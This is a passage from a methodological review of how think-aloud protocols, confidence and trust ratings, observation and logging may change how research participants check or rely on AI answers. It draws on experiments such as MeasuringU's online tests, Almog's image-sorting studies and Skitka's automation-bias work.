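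The results differed when participants were interrupted. Every 15 to 25 seconds, a sound, a white square on the screen, or both signalled that another small task was waiting, and participants had five seconds to click on it. People who thought aloud took slightly longer to deal with these interruptions (3.71 seconds against 3.38). When only the white square appeared, the think-aloud group solved 63% of the codes and the control group 39%. When there was a sound, the groups did about equally well. Hertzum and Holmegaard found no explanation that fitted all their results. They tested more than a dozen measures on small groups, so some of the differences may be due to chance. If the differences are real, think-aloud may be harmless in a quiet laboratory but change performance when messages keep appearing on the screen.

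*Crowdsourced Think-Aloud Studies* (Cutler, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found more mouse clicks, higher completion rates and longer task times when usability testers ask participants questions during a task. The extra clicks are a particular concern for studies of checking, because researchers may count them as checks.

Between January and September 2022, MeasuringU, a usability research firm, ran ten online experiments with no researcher present and a final sample of 423 people. The firm randomly assigned participants to think aloud or not while they attempted one task on a travel, property or restaurant website, such as finding a hotel's price. Those who thought aloud took 17% longer on average, 312 seconds against 267. Among people who completed the task successfully, the difference was 20%. Results varied across the experiments, from 7% less time when thinking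 aloud to 39% more.

Sauro and Lewis report in *10 Key Takeaways from the Latest Research on Thinking Aloud* that thinking aloud made little difference to completion rates in most of the firm's ten experiments. But in one experiment the rate was 24 points higher without it, and in another it was 23 points higher with it. This resembles the opposite effects in Russo and colleagues' experiment, but the evidence is weaker because large differences will sometimes arise by chance in groups of only 12 to 24 people.

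Participants in these tests explained themselves as well as reporting their thoughts, so they were not doing pure think-aloud. In the 27 recordings that MeasuringU coded, explanations made up 27% of the talking time. The instructional video may have encouraged this, since about half of it showed people explaining themselves. The firm estimates that the explanations could account for about half of the extra task time. In a separate eye-tracking study, MeasuringU found that thinking aloud also affected where and how people looked at home pages. A similar shift on a page of AI output could determine whether a participant notices the links to its sources.

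### How dropout can make people look more careful

Some people leave a study when they learn they have to think aloud. In four of the firm's online studies, 314 people had already started when the software asked a randomly chosen group of them to think aloud and share their screens. Sauro and Lewis report that 50% of this group dropped out, compared with 19% of those who only had to share their screens.

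Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but they may no longer be alike after so many people have left. Suppose that half of all participants are careful and check 50% of AI answers, while the other half are quick and check 20%. Thinking aloud changes nobody's behavior, but 70% of the careful people are willing to do it and only 30% of the quick ones. Out of 100 people, 35 careful and 15 quick participants remain. Their average checking rate is

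(35 × 50% + 15 × 20%) / 50 = 41%.

If careful and quick people drop out of the silent group at the same rate, its average stays at 35%. The researchers would then report that thinking aloud raised checking by 6 points when it had only changed who stayed. The same kind of selection could explain part of the 20% difference in task time. MeasuringU kept only the think-aloud participants who shared their audio and spoke, and it acknowledges that these people may be more deliberate or tech-savvy than those who left.

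The bias could also go in the opposite direction if the people who stay are mainly confident talkers who rarely look anything up. Sauro and Lewis report a difference in age, with people aged 18 to 24 making up 31% of those who declined to take part in think-aloud studies but 14% of those who completed them. To reduce the problem, researchers can have all participants agree to think aloud and set up a microphone before assigning them to groups. Both groups then consist of people willing to talk, although the results may not apply to people who aren't.

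### Task features that predict an effect

The experiments suggest that researchers should consider four features of a task before using think-aloud, though none reliably predicts the result.

Memory load makes harm more likely. In the addition task, students had to keep partial sums in mind and could not go back to an earlier column. But multiplying the numbers in a gamble also requires people to remember partial results, and accuracy on that task rose. This may be because the gambles allowed shortcuts, so people could improve by giving them up. Someone who compares a chatbot's figure with one in a report can usually look at both again, so the load stays low unless she is switching between many tabs.

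Non-verbal material predicts harm from thinking aloud less consistently. Thinking aloud was associated with worse performance on spatial problems, but it helped older adults on Raven's matrices and did students no measurable harm there. The students who misread graphs while thinking aloud were working with material that Ali and Peebles considered easy to describe. Researchers who study how people check AI-made images or charts therefore have more reason to include a silent group, but those who study text cannot assume that thinking aloud won't affect their results.

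People who set their own pace can compensate for the demands of speaking by taking longer, as the language learners did, but there is little evidence that this protects their performance. Hertzum and Holmegaard's time limit did not make thinking aloud more disruptive, and the graph readers who thought aloud did worse even though they had as long as they wanted.

Room for more effort may matter most when people check AI answers, because a participant can accept an answer at a glance or spend ten minutes looking for a second source. Most people in Kim and colleagues' online experiment never clicked a source. If thinking aloud makes people try harder, they could check much more often, though their accuracy might rise much less. This prediction is based on experiments with gambles and puzzles, none of which counted how often people checked an AI's answers.

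## The case that asking for reasons and ratings changes checking

Ericsson and Simon's theory holds that plain think-aloud does not change people's thinking, but that questions that bring something new to mind can. In the 94-study meta-analysis, people who had to explain themselves did better than silent controls, which fits this view. Studies of AI checking include many such questions. Participants rate their confidence and their trust in the AI, and interviewers ask them why they acted as they did.

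### Four prompts about one answer

Suppose a chatbot says that traction relieves low back pain, and the participant finds this plausible and accepts it without opening a source. The researcher could then say one of four things.

The prompt "Keep talking" lets a participant choose what to talk about. She may say that the answer sounds right and that she is moving on. She has no reason to mention the source unless she was already wondering about it.

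Asking a participant why she accepted an AI answer makes her look for a reason, and she may not have had one. If she can say only that the answer sounded medical, she may realize how little she had to go on and open a source next time. But she may also think of a good reason and become more confident in an answer she had barely considered.

A participant who is asked "How confident are you?" may estimate the chance that the AI's answer is right. If she settles on 60%, she has noticed a 40% chance of error that she might otherwise have ignored. She may instead think about herself, for example how much she usually knows about health, and learn nothing about the answer.

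The question "How thoroughly did you check?" is about the participant's own conduct. If she didn't check, she now knows that the researcher is interested in checking. Double and Birney note that being measured generally makes people do more of what is good for them, and that researchers have used measurement to help people exercise more and smoke less. Most people probably think they ought to check, so this prompt seems the most likely of the four to increase checking, though direct evidence is lacking.

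The last three prompts come after she has accepted the answer, so they can affect that decision only if she is allowed to go back. Otherwise they affect how she handles the answers that follow. Researchers can test this by not telling participants in advance that a question is coming. Participants who get the question and those who don't should then behave alike on the first AI answer and differ only from the second onward.

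### Confidence ratings

Many theories of decision-making hold that people compute their confidence automatically, as *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making* points out. If so, asking for a confidence rating should be as harmless as asking people to say their thoughts aloud, because they only report a feeling they already have. Experiments have given mixed results.

Double and Birney's review reports that, in their own experiment, students solved more of Raven's matrices when they rated their confidence after each problem than when they did not, and took no longer. *Do Confidence Ratings Reactively Modify Children’s Academic Assessment Performance?* describes a similar experiment in which people had 20 minutes for 20 problems and answered "How confident are you in your answer" on a six-point scale.

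Double and Birney then repeated the comparison with older adults, after measuring their reasoning ability and how confident they were in it. This time the group that gave ratings did no better on average than the control group. But giving ratings improved the performance of people who were confident in their reasoning and worsened the performance of those who were not, even after the researchers controlled for ability. Double and Birney conclude that comparing averages cannot rule out reactivity.

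Researchers who study AI use often test whether confident people check less, and asking for ratings could create that pattern. Suppose that confident and unconfident people both check 30% of AI answers when nobody asks them for ratings, and that asking lowers the figure to 20% for confident people and raises it to 40% for the others. The average would still be 30%, but the researcher would now find that confidence predicts checking.

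The wording of the question also matters. In a later experiment, some participants solving reasoning problems also rated how confident they were that two squares had the same color. These unrelated ratings still changed their performance on the problems, in a way that again depended on their self-confidence. The effect disappeared when the unrelated ratings did not use the word "confident", and it weakened in a second experiment that replaced the word with "likely". Asking "how likely is it that this answer is correct?" may therefore affect performance less than asking how confident someone is.

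Several studies found little or no effect. Giving ratings did not change people's answers to general knowledge questions, and it made little difference when they looked for a word that linked several others. In the children's study, which followed pupils for three years, confidence ratings did not change scores on school tests. But *Sophisticated Statistics Cannot Compensate for Method Effects If Quantifiable Structure Is Compromised* reports that senior managers did worse on Raven's matrices when they gave ratings. Double and Birney add that the managers did better on the easy problems and worse on the hard ones.

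The general knowledge, word-linking and manager results are weaker than they look because each comparison was made between separate studies, so people who were asked for ratings may have differed in other ways from people who weren't. The general knowledge questions are the most similar to a chatbot's factual claims, but even that result may not carry over, because people answering from memory gain little by trying harder, while people who doubt a chatbot can look up the answer.

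### Why a rating might change behavior

Double and Birney's main explanation is that giving a rating directs a person's attention to certain cues, which are the information she uses to judge how well she is doing. Performance should improve if those cues are related to accuracy and suffer if they distract from better ones. For example, a participant who rates a chatbot's answer might usefully notice that it cites no source, or she might notice how smoothly it reads, which doesn't help her judge whether it is right.

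Another explanation is that ratings change people's goals. In one timed reasoning test, people who gave confidence ratings got a larger share of the problems they attempted right, but did no better overall. In another experiment, people who gave ratings did better on the test itself but worse on a surprise test of the rules they had been using. Double and Birney suggest that ratings made people concentrate on getting the current problem right. In a study of AI checking, ratings could lead participants to check each answer more carefully but judge fewer answers in an hour. Participants might also learn less about where the AI tends to go wrong.

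The third possible explanation is that the question activates beliefs people already hold about themselves. This best explains why confident and unconfident people reacted in opposite ways, and why one word could change the effect. Confident people may persist with a hard problem while others give up, which could mean accepting a chatbot's answer when one is available.

*Diminished reactivity effect of confidence rating on perceptual decision-making in depression* suggests that repeated requests for ratings may simply make people less certain. In the paper's experiment, people who rated their confidence took longer over simple visual decisions and wanted more evidence before making them. Accuracy rose in healthy participants but not in participants with depression. If the same happens with AI answers, asking for ratings would lead people to check more, but not everyone would get more answers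 right.

### Judgments of learning

Psychologists have studied these explanations most closely with judgments of learning, in which people memorizing word pairs estimate how likely they are to remember each pair. A meta-analysis summarized in *Do Judgments of Learning Impair Recall When Uninformative Cues Are Salient?* found that making these estimates had no significant effect on memory overall. The estimates improved memory for related pairs, such as "bread" and "butter", by 0.32 standard deviations, but not for unrelated pairs. Another meta-analysis found that people remembered slightly more (0.08 standard deviations) when they made the judgment after a delay than immediately.

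The difference between related and unrelated pairs supports the cue-based explanation, because judging a related pair gives someone reason to think about the relationship, which later helps her recall the pair. In one experiment in *Exploring the Role of Attentional Reorienting in the Reactive Effects*, a cross on the screen interrupted the comparison group for half a second while they studied each pair. The results suggested that redirecting attention could not fully explain the benefit for related pairs.

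Evidence also suggests that judgments of learning change people's strategies. *Instructed learning strategy use eliminates negative reactivity of immediate judgments of learning* (Ingendahl and Undorf, 2026) found that the judgments' harmful effects disappeared when people were told which learning strategy to use. *Judgments of learning impair rule-based discovery* (Double, Tran and Goldwater, 2025) found that the judgments made people worse at discovering rules, which could matter to someone trying to work out which kinds of question a chatbot gets wrong.

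*Making Judgments of Learning Increases Restudy Choices* reports that people who make these judgments more often choose to study material again. This is the finding closest to checking because restudying, like opening a source, is an optional step that takes time and may turn out to be unnecessary. But people who restudy words are preparing for a test they know is coming, while someone who accepts a chatbot's answer may never find out whether it was right.

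### Trust ratings and AI advice

Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, had users rate their trust in an AI after each of 30 problems. The problems were science questions for most users and diagnoses for medical doctors. On each one, users answered alone, saw the AI's prediction, gave a final answer and learned whether it was right, then rated their trust from 0 to 10.

Doctors relied on the AI more when they had just reported trusting it. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, against 40% otherwise. Asking for ratings may have strengthened this link. A doctor who has just rated her trust in the AI at 9 may feel she ought to accept its next diagnosis, when she would otherwise have judged the case on its own. Double and Birney suspect that confidence ratings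 similarly inflate the correlation between confidence and performance.

But the trust ratings may have added little in this set-up, because users had just learned whether the AI was right and had rated their confidence in their own answers. The interface gave them no sources to open, so the results concern reliance, not whether ratings make people check.

### When "think aloud" includes questions

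In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied how people use an AI system for fact-checking and published the script of their think-aloud sessions. They asked participants to describe their impressions and thought processes and to "talk through your decisions as you make them". They also warned participants that they might be asked to explain why they did something.

When a participant fell silent, the researcher could choose from a list of questions, including why the participant had checked the evidence, the AI's explanation or its certainty score, and why she felt confident or not. Ericsson and Simon would have the researcher say only "keep talking". People often fall silent when a task is demanding, so the questions may have come when they were most likely to interfere with it.

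The sessions were a pre-test with five people, but they shaped the main experiment. After three sessions, Warren and colleagues saw that participants concentrated on reading the evidence and paid little attention to the AI. So they stopped asking participants whether each claim was true and instead asked whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research. They also limited each claim to five minutes. Their explanation, that people could judge the claims from the evidence alone, is reasonable. But an interviewer's questions about the evidence could also have made people read more of it, and the researchers could not tell without a silent group for comparison.

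The main experiment gives some support to their reading. Its 208 participants worked online without thinking aloud, yet 64% opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Warren and colleagues suggest that evidence on the same screen is easier to open than a link, and that fact-checking may have felt more serious than answering ordinary questions.

The questions in the online experiment may have contributed too. After each claim, participants rated their confidence and marked which information they had used, from a list that included the evidence, so anyone who had skipped the documents on one claim was reminded of them before the next. Even the first claim may not be a clean baseline, because participants had already completed a practice example.

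People who saw no explanation from the AI opened all the documents more often (83%) than those who saw either of two kinds of explanation (55% and 57%). All three groups answered the same questions, so the questions alone cannot have produced this gap, but they could have widened it. Double and Birney describe an experiment in which a hard-to-read font helped people solve problems on a screen and hindered them on paper, but only when they also rated their confidence.

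### Questions designed to make people check

Some designers deliberately interrupt AI users with questions so that they have to reason before they can accept the AI's advice, for example by making them give their own answer first. This is called cognitive forcing, and its effects show how much a question can change checking when it is chosen for that purpose.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

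The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental effort. Asking both these and the what-if questions seemed to be ineffective or even harmful. If people had benefited just from pausing to think, the group that answered both kinds should have done at least as well as the others, so what the questions made people think about apparently mattered more. Participants considered the what-if questions more helpful, even though the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance more.

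Forcing methods do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. According to *AI Watchdog*, the methods failed particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. An interviewer's occasional "why?" may often have no effect either, since even carefully chosen questions can fail.

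An intervention can also make people more suspicious without making them better at spotting errors. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people advice from a language model as they answered logic questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar. Some saw a warning to verify the advice, some saw its uncertain parts highlighted, and some got guidance without a direct answer. The interventions reduced reliance on bad advice, but generally on good advice too. If researchers' requests for reasons and ratings work the same way, their effect on accuracy will depend on how often the AI is right.

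Bo and colleagues also had everyone answer each question before seeing the advice. This let them see who changed their mind, but it was also partly meant to make participants engage with the task. They warn that showing the advice immediately can lead to artificially high overreliance. Committing to an answer first is a standard form of cognitive forcing. Srinivasan and Thomason used the same procedure, and Mayerhofer and colleagues collected an answer before each health search. All three studies may therefore underestimate how much people rely on AI when they haven't first worked out their own answer.

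### People who say that speaking helps them reflect

In *PointAloud*, Gmeiner, Fitzmaurice and colleagues (2026) asked 12 professionals to think aloud while they planned apartments with design software that turned their speech into notes. One said that speaking "helps me to reflect on my own thinking", and another said it forced them to organize their thoughts. If these two participants are right, speaking may change how people work even when nobody asks them a question.

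These remarks are weak evidence, because the participants thought aloud with both versions of the software and never did a comparable task in silence. People can also misjudge which kind of prompt helps them, as the writing experiment showed.

The software may also have helped participants reflect. It displayed short suggestions and questions beside the pointer. After seeing one about glare from the windows, a participant immediately proposed external shutters. But most participants replied to few of these prompts, and one person gave 24 of the roughly 57 replies. The prompts are therefore unlikely to explain everything the participants said about speaking.

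### Reasoning aloud to a chatbot

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) studied people who explained their thinking to an AI without having to. In the larger of its two sets of puzzles, 111 people played the end of a game of Othello with help from a chatbot, then played two similar positions alone. The researchers counted how many of each person's messages contained reasoning, such as why a certain square looked good.

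People who reasoned more in their messages did better when they later played alone (a rank correlation of +0.36). Those who more often just asked for the next move did worse (−0.22). An earlier study of 139 Connect Four players found a similar link between reasoning and later performance. Li and colleagues also compared the Othello players with 100 people who had no AI help. Players who reasoned in at least 40% of their messages finished the later games with 1.78 more discs than this group, on a board of 64 squares.

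Li and colleagues describe this as an association, because they did not assign anyone to reason aloud. People who pay close attention to the board may both write more about it and learn more from it. The association remained after the researchers controlled for players' first moves and self-rated skill, but these are weak controls because they predicted later play poorly even among people without AI.

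A chatbot also replies, which a researcher running a think-aloud session tries not to do. One player wrote that her opponent could not take a certain corner. The chatbot explained why the opponent could, and she realized she had overlooked diagonal lines. She may have learned more from the correction than from putting her reasoning into words.

While the chatbot was helping, reasoning in players' messages had almost no correlation with how well they played (−0.05), but asking for the next move correlated with better play (+0.38). The researchers had given the chatbot the best move each time, so players had little to gain by questioning it. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people who reason aloud are better at noticing when an AI is wrong.

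## The case that being observed matters more than speaking

People who think aloud usually have a listener. On this view, the listener changes their checking more than the talking does.

If being observed matters more than speaking, comparison with a silent control group won't show the effect when the researcher watches that group too, as in Byrd and colleagues' campus experiment. Ali and Peebles did separate speech from observation, and their result counts against this view, since students who read graphs aloud did about equally badly with and without the experimenter present. Nobody appears to have run a similar comparison on people checking AI answers, so the case depends on experiments in which people worked silently and only the audience, or what it could see, changed.

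### Three ways an audience can change checking

Suppose the participant with the back-pain question knows that a researcher can see her screen. If she wants to look careful, she will favor checks the researcher can see, such as opening a link and scrolling through the page, even if she takes nothing in. She would click more than if she were unobserved, but she might not find any more errors.

She may also expect to have to justify her decision. Looking for a reason to support her answer could lead her to read the source properly, but she could also choose whichever answer is easiest to defend. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that accountable people often try harder and make better decisions, but that anticipating what a third party prefers can make decisions worse.

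Finally, she may guess the study's purpose. If the invitation mentioned overreliance on AI, she could infer that the researcher hopes she will catch mistakes, and reject answers she would normally accept. Psychologists call this a demand effect. It can happen with nobody watching, since a person alone at home can guess the purpose from a consent form.

Participants would have no reason to perform checks for show if researchers didn't watch the screen, and no need for justifications if researchers promised not to ask questions. Neither change would stop them from acting on a guess about the study's purpose.

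The term "Hawthorne effect" covers all three, so it is a poor guide to what will happen in a particular study. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic Review of the Hawthorne Effect*, found 19 studies designed to measure how taking part in research changes behavior. Eight were randomized trials, and most of the 19 concerned health. Most found some effect, but the studies differed too much in what they did for the reviewers to identify one common Hawthorne effect. They concluded that little is known about when such effects occur, how large they are or what causes them.

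### Two experiments on visible reliance

Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested whether people use AI differently when someone else can see how much they rely on it. He hired 450 freelancers in the United States through Upwork, an online labor market, for what looked like an ordinary image-sorting job, advertised at $10 for about half an hour. He told them about the research afterwards.

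Each worker sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. For each image, they chose a category and then saw the AI's choice. If the choices differed, they could keep their own or switch to the AI's. The workers knew the AI was right 85% of the time.

They also knew that a human resources (HR) specialist would review their anonymized results, and that 30% of them would receive an offer to repeat the job for $20. What the specialist could see depended on the group:

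- In the control group of 150 workers, the specialist saw only the percentage of final answers that were correct.
- In a second group of 150, the specialist also saw how often each worker had switched to the AI's answer.
- In a third group, the specialist saw the same two figures, and workers read that the specialist already knew about their good record on Upwork. After one worker withdrew from the study, this group had 149 people.

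Every worker read that the specialist would judge them by how accurate they were likely to be in another session of the same AI-assisted task. Workers therefore had no stated reason to avoid the AI if following it made them more accurate. The two groups whose reliance was visible behaved almost identically, so Almog combined them.

Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, had already run a similar test without the career incentive. The 220 participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, and did the same image task. They received $7, plus a $5 bonus if their final answer on one randomly chosen image was correct. Everyone had to join a video call of one or two minutes to learn whether they had won the bonus. Half knew in advance that the researcher on the call would review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and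 compare this with the average. They only had to listen during the call, and the researcher's opinion of them did not affect their pay.

The table compares the two experiments. "n.s." marks a difference that is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

| Outcome | Upwork: reliance hidden | Upwork: reliance visible | Prolific: no review | Prolific: review expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
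| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% | 44.0% | 39.5% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% | 78.7% | 71.8% |
| First choice correct | 55.3% | 56.1% (n.s.) | 46.8% | 47.3% (n.s.) |
| Final answer correct | 79.1% | 76.4% | 80.9% | 78.2% |
| Time on first choice | 21.3 s | 23.4 s (n.s.) | 14.5 s | 15.9 s (n.s.) |
| Time deciding whether to switch | 10.1 s | 9.4 s (n.s.) | 6.7 s | 6.1 s (n.s.) |

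In both experiments, people followed the AI less often when someone else would see how much they relied on it, and their final answers became less accurate, by 2.7 percentage points in each experiment. On Upwork, workers whose reliance would be visible spent about 10% longer on their first choices. This is weak evidence of extra effort, and those choices were no more accurate.

### Did people become better at spotting the AI's mistakes?

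Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible followed it less, and they could have done so by rejecting only its mistakes. To test this, Almog took the control group's answers and randomly undid 14% of the switches to the AI's suggestions. Those suggestions had raised the control group's accuracy by 23.8 points over their first choices, and the random changes reduced that gain to 20.4 points. The workers with visible reliance gained 20.3 points, about what they would have gained by rejecting suggestions at random.

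These figures also give a rough estimate of the effect on error detection. Per 100 images, visible workers made 4.3 fewer switches and gained 3.5 fewer correct answers from the AI. So about 3.5 or more of the extra suggestions they rejected must have been right, and at most about 0.8 were wrong. Since the AI made about 15 mistakes per 100 images, visible workers rejected at most roughly 5% more of its mistakes. The estimate uses group averages and ignores sampling error, but it suggests that most of the extra suggestions they rejected were correct.

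This does more harm than Almog's model of the workers would predict. In the model, a worker compares p, her confidence in her own answer, with κ, the chance that the AI is right. If nobody sees whether she relies on the AI, she does best to switch to its answer whenever p is below κ. If she expects a penalty for relying on it, worth λ in units of accuracy, she switches only when p is below κ − λ, so she keeps her own answer when the AI is only somewhat more likely to be right.

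To estimate the penalty, Almog asked 93 of the rehired workers to score 20 profiles of other workers. The evaluators could earn more by favoring people who later proved accurate. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a worker's score by about 1 point, and an extra point of reliance on the AI lowered it by 0.36. If workers had expected exactly this penalty, λ would be 0.36. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, the threshold would fall from 85% to 49%, so a worker who was 60% sure would keep her own answer.

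Under this rule, each rejected suggestion should reduce the number of correct answers by at most 0.36 on average. The actual reduction was at least 0.6 (2.7 divided by 4.3). Either the workers expected a harsher penalty, or they were bad at judging which of their own answers were likely to be right. The second explanation would also be a problem for studies of AI checking, since participants who can't tell when they need help won't know which answers to check.

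### What people wanted their behavior to show

Neither experiment required people to justify their choices. The Upwork workers had no reason to think they were in a study, so they could not have guessed its purpose, though they could have guessed what the employer valued. The Prolific participants knew they were in a study, but pleasing the researcher would not have earned them more money. The wish to make a good impression is the motive most likely to apply in both experiments.

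It is less clear that people wanted to look careful. After the Upwork job, workers chose which of three qualities the employer should mention in public feedback. In the control group, 57.3% chose effort, 30.8% skill and 11.9% confidence in their own judgment. The share choosing confidence was 25.8% in the groups whose feedback would also reveal whether they had used the AI more than average. Almog concludes that workers feared that relying on AI would make them look unsure of themselves. But the instructions to these groups also warned that heavy reliance might worry future employers and said the chosen sentence could help, which may have steered workers toward that choice.

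The fear was realistic, because when workers scored one another, they preferred people who had relied less on the AI to reach the same final accuracy. This preference may be reasonable, since someone who reaches 80% while changing fewer answers probably got more right unaided. Reassuring workers that the specialist already knew about their good record did not help. Some said the reassurance raised expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

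In the Prolific experiment, 42 of the 110 people who expected a review said they felt uncomfortable about the call, compared with 27 of the 110 in the control group. Participants' guesses about the study's purpose could still have contributed, since a promised comparison with the average may suggest that the researcher disapproves of heavy AI use. Almog used neutral wording and argues that responding to an authority figure is part of what he wanted to measure. Either reaction would distort the results of a study on how people check AI answers when they are alone.

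The Prolific experiment also suggested that the effect of an expected review depends on ethnicity. White participants showed no response to it, while participants from ethnic minorities reduced their use of the AI by 9.6 points more than white participants did. But Almog describes this analysis as exploratory, and the larger Upwork experiment showed no sign of such a difference.

### Switching to the AI's answer is not checking it

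In both experiments, someone would learn how well each participant had done. The HR specialist saw every worker's accuracy, and everyone on Prolific had a video call about their bonus. The experiments therefore measured the effect of making reliance visible to an existing observer. No group worked entirely unobserved, so the experiments cannot show the overall effect of being observed.

The experiments also left people with little to check. A worker who doubted the AI could only look at the blurred image again, and could not open a source, run a test or ask a colleague. In both experiments, people took slightly less time to decide whether to switch when their reliance was visible, so their decision times give no sign that they looked harder.

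Trying harder might not have helped Almog's participants. He chose a task on which effort makes little difference, and when he compared answers from the same person, those that took 10 seconds longer were 2.2 points less likely to be correct. But when people check a chatbot's claim about back pain, extra effort could lead them to a source that settles the question. Being watched might then improve their accuracy if it makes them more skeptical and they follow up their doubts.

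### Accountability for accuracy can reduce errors

In older research on automated aids, people had something reliable to check against. In *Automation*, Skitka had 80 students complete simulated flights in which they steered toward a moving target, watched gauges and pressed buttons as they passed points on a map. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave the wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could check an instruction with a glance.

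Many students with the aid did not act on what they could have seen by glancing at the gauges. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students who had no aid and had to watch the gauges themselves. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 23.1% followed all six. Researchers call this automation bias. The aid was still useful overall, since students responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events with it and 84 without it.

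Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested whether accountability would reduce such errors in a similar task. Some students had to answer for their overall performance, some for the accuracy of their decisions, and some only for a narrower goal, such as responding quickly or staying on target. A control group answered for nothing. Students made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for overall performance or accuracy, but not when they were accountable only for a narrower goal. To avoid following a wrong instruction, a student has to consult the gauges or map and believe them over the aid, so the result suggests that these two kinds of accountability improve checking.

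This is compatible with the Upwork result. All of Almog's workers were already accountable for accuracy, so his comparison shows what happened when they also became accountable for how they used the AI. The students only had to appear accurate, so they were better off trying to be accurate, but the workers faced a conflict between being accurate and appearing not to need help.

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. The experiment is weak evidence because each combination of aid and accountability had only 13 students on average, but it fits the idea that accountability helps most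 when the automation often fails.

Accountability has been less effective with professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, gave pilots simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) similarly reports that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation verified it more. But conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more, whatever a researcher tells them. Pilots are also already responsible for passengers' lives, so an experimenter may be able to add little to their sense of accountability. The same could be true of doctors or lawyers in a study of AI checking.

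### Monitoring at work

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) combined 94 independent samples totalling 23,461 people and found no evidence that monitoring improved workers' performance. If being observed generally made people more careful, their performance should have improved. Monitoring increased stress, whatever form it took. Workers had better attitudes when employers were open about the monitoring and made it less invasive.

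These results count against a general benefit from observation, but observation could still change how people check. As with think-aloud, an average effect near zero could result from gains in some jobs and losses in others. Workers might also check more while completing less, or concentrate on whatever the software records. For example, an employer who counts how many AI answers a worker reviews per hour gives her a reason to review them quickly. In research, screen recorders and eye trackers may similarly make participants feel watched, even with no researcher in the room.

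### When other people can read the chat

People can also observe each other's AI use. For *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 245 people and interviewed 36 to study how people in Korea shared paid accounts for ChatGPT and other AI services, often with relatives, friends or coworkers. People who share an account can usually read each other's conversations.

Many users had an unwritten rule against reading other people's chats, but 30 of the 36 interviewees admitted doing it. Some were curious, and others wanted to learn to write better prompts. Reading other people's chats also reminded them that others could read theirs.

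One of them wrote more formally because the others could see their exact wording. Some avoided personal questions, deleted conversations afterwards or opened a separate free account for private use. One deleted everything, partly because someone might think "he doesn't even know this". Others wanted people to read their prompts and polished them to make a better impression, including one who reworded English exercises to make their own English look better.

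Song and colleagues did not measure checking, but users do some checking in the chat, such as asking the chatbot for its source, challenging a doubtful claim or requesting a simpler explanation. A user who is afraid of looking ignorant might skip a basic follow-up question and accept an answer she doesn't fully understand, while one who wants to look rigorous might ask for sources she never opens.

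Moving to a private account can also mislead researchers, because the shared account's log would show less checking even if the person checked just as much as before. A researcher who compared shared and private accounts might conclude that observation had made people careless when it had only led them to ask their questions elsewhere. Hiding behavior is harder in a supervised session, but a participant can still leave a doubt unspoken and look up the answer afterward.

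The study can't show how common these changes are or how much difference they make. The researchers recruited mainly through personal contacts, social media and university communities, relied on what people said about themselves, and had no matching group of people with private accounts. Some interviewees found it easier to share with strangers than with friends, so the size of an audience may matter less than who is in it.

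### Which way observation pushes

People seem to adjust the behavior they believe an observer can see and will judge. When the observer could see reliance on the AI, people relied on it less. Students who were held accountable for accuracy made fewer errors. A participant who knows that a researcher is counting the sources they open will therefore probably open more of them, but no experiment described above tested this.

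The prediction also depends on what people think the observer admires. In Almog's experiments, participants apparently wanted to seem independent of the AI. In a company that rewards employees for using AI, the same wish to make a good impression could lead them to accept more of its answers, including wrong ones. In a study advertised as research on AI mistakes, participants may reject more.

Lower reliance under observation is therefore weak evidence of better checking. Almog's workers became more skeptical, but mostly of correct suggestions. If people adopt fewer AI answers when they share their screens, a researcher would have to count the correct and incorrect answers they rejected separately before concluding that they found more errors.

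## How logging tools and sensors can alter checking

Researchers can also record checking without asking anyone to speak. Passive logging records actions people would take anyway, such as clicks, prompts and keystrokes. Active logging requires extra actions, like clicking to uncover information, tagging each check or writing down each step. Worn or visible sensors, such as eye trackers, smart glasses and watches, record gaze or bodily signals.

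Passive logging adds no work, so it can change checking only if people know about it, and probably only if they care what the record will show. Participants can work out which behavior interests the researcher more easily from "we will count the sources you open" than from the vaguer "we will record your use of this website". In Almog's Upwork experiment, the software recorded every worker's choices, but workers followed the AI less only when a specialist would see how often they had followed it.

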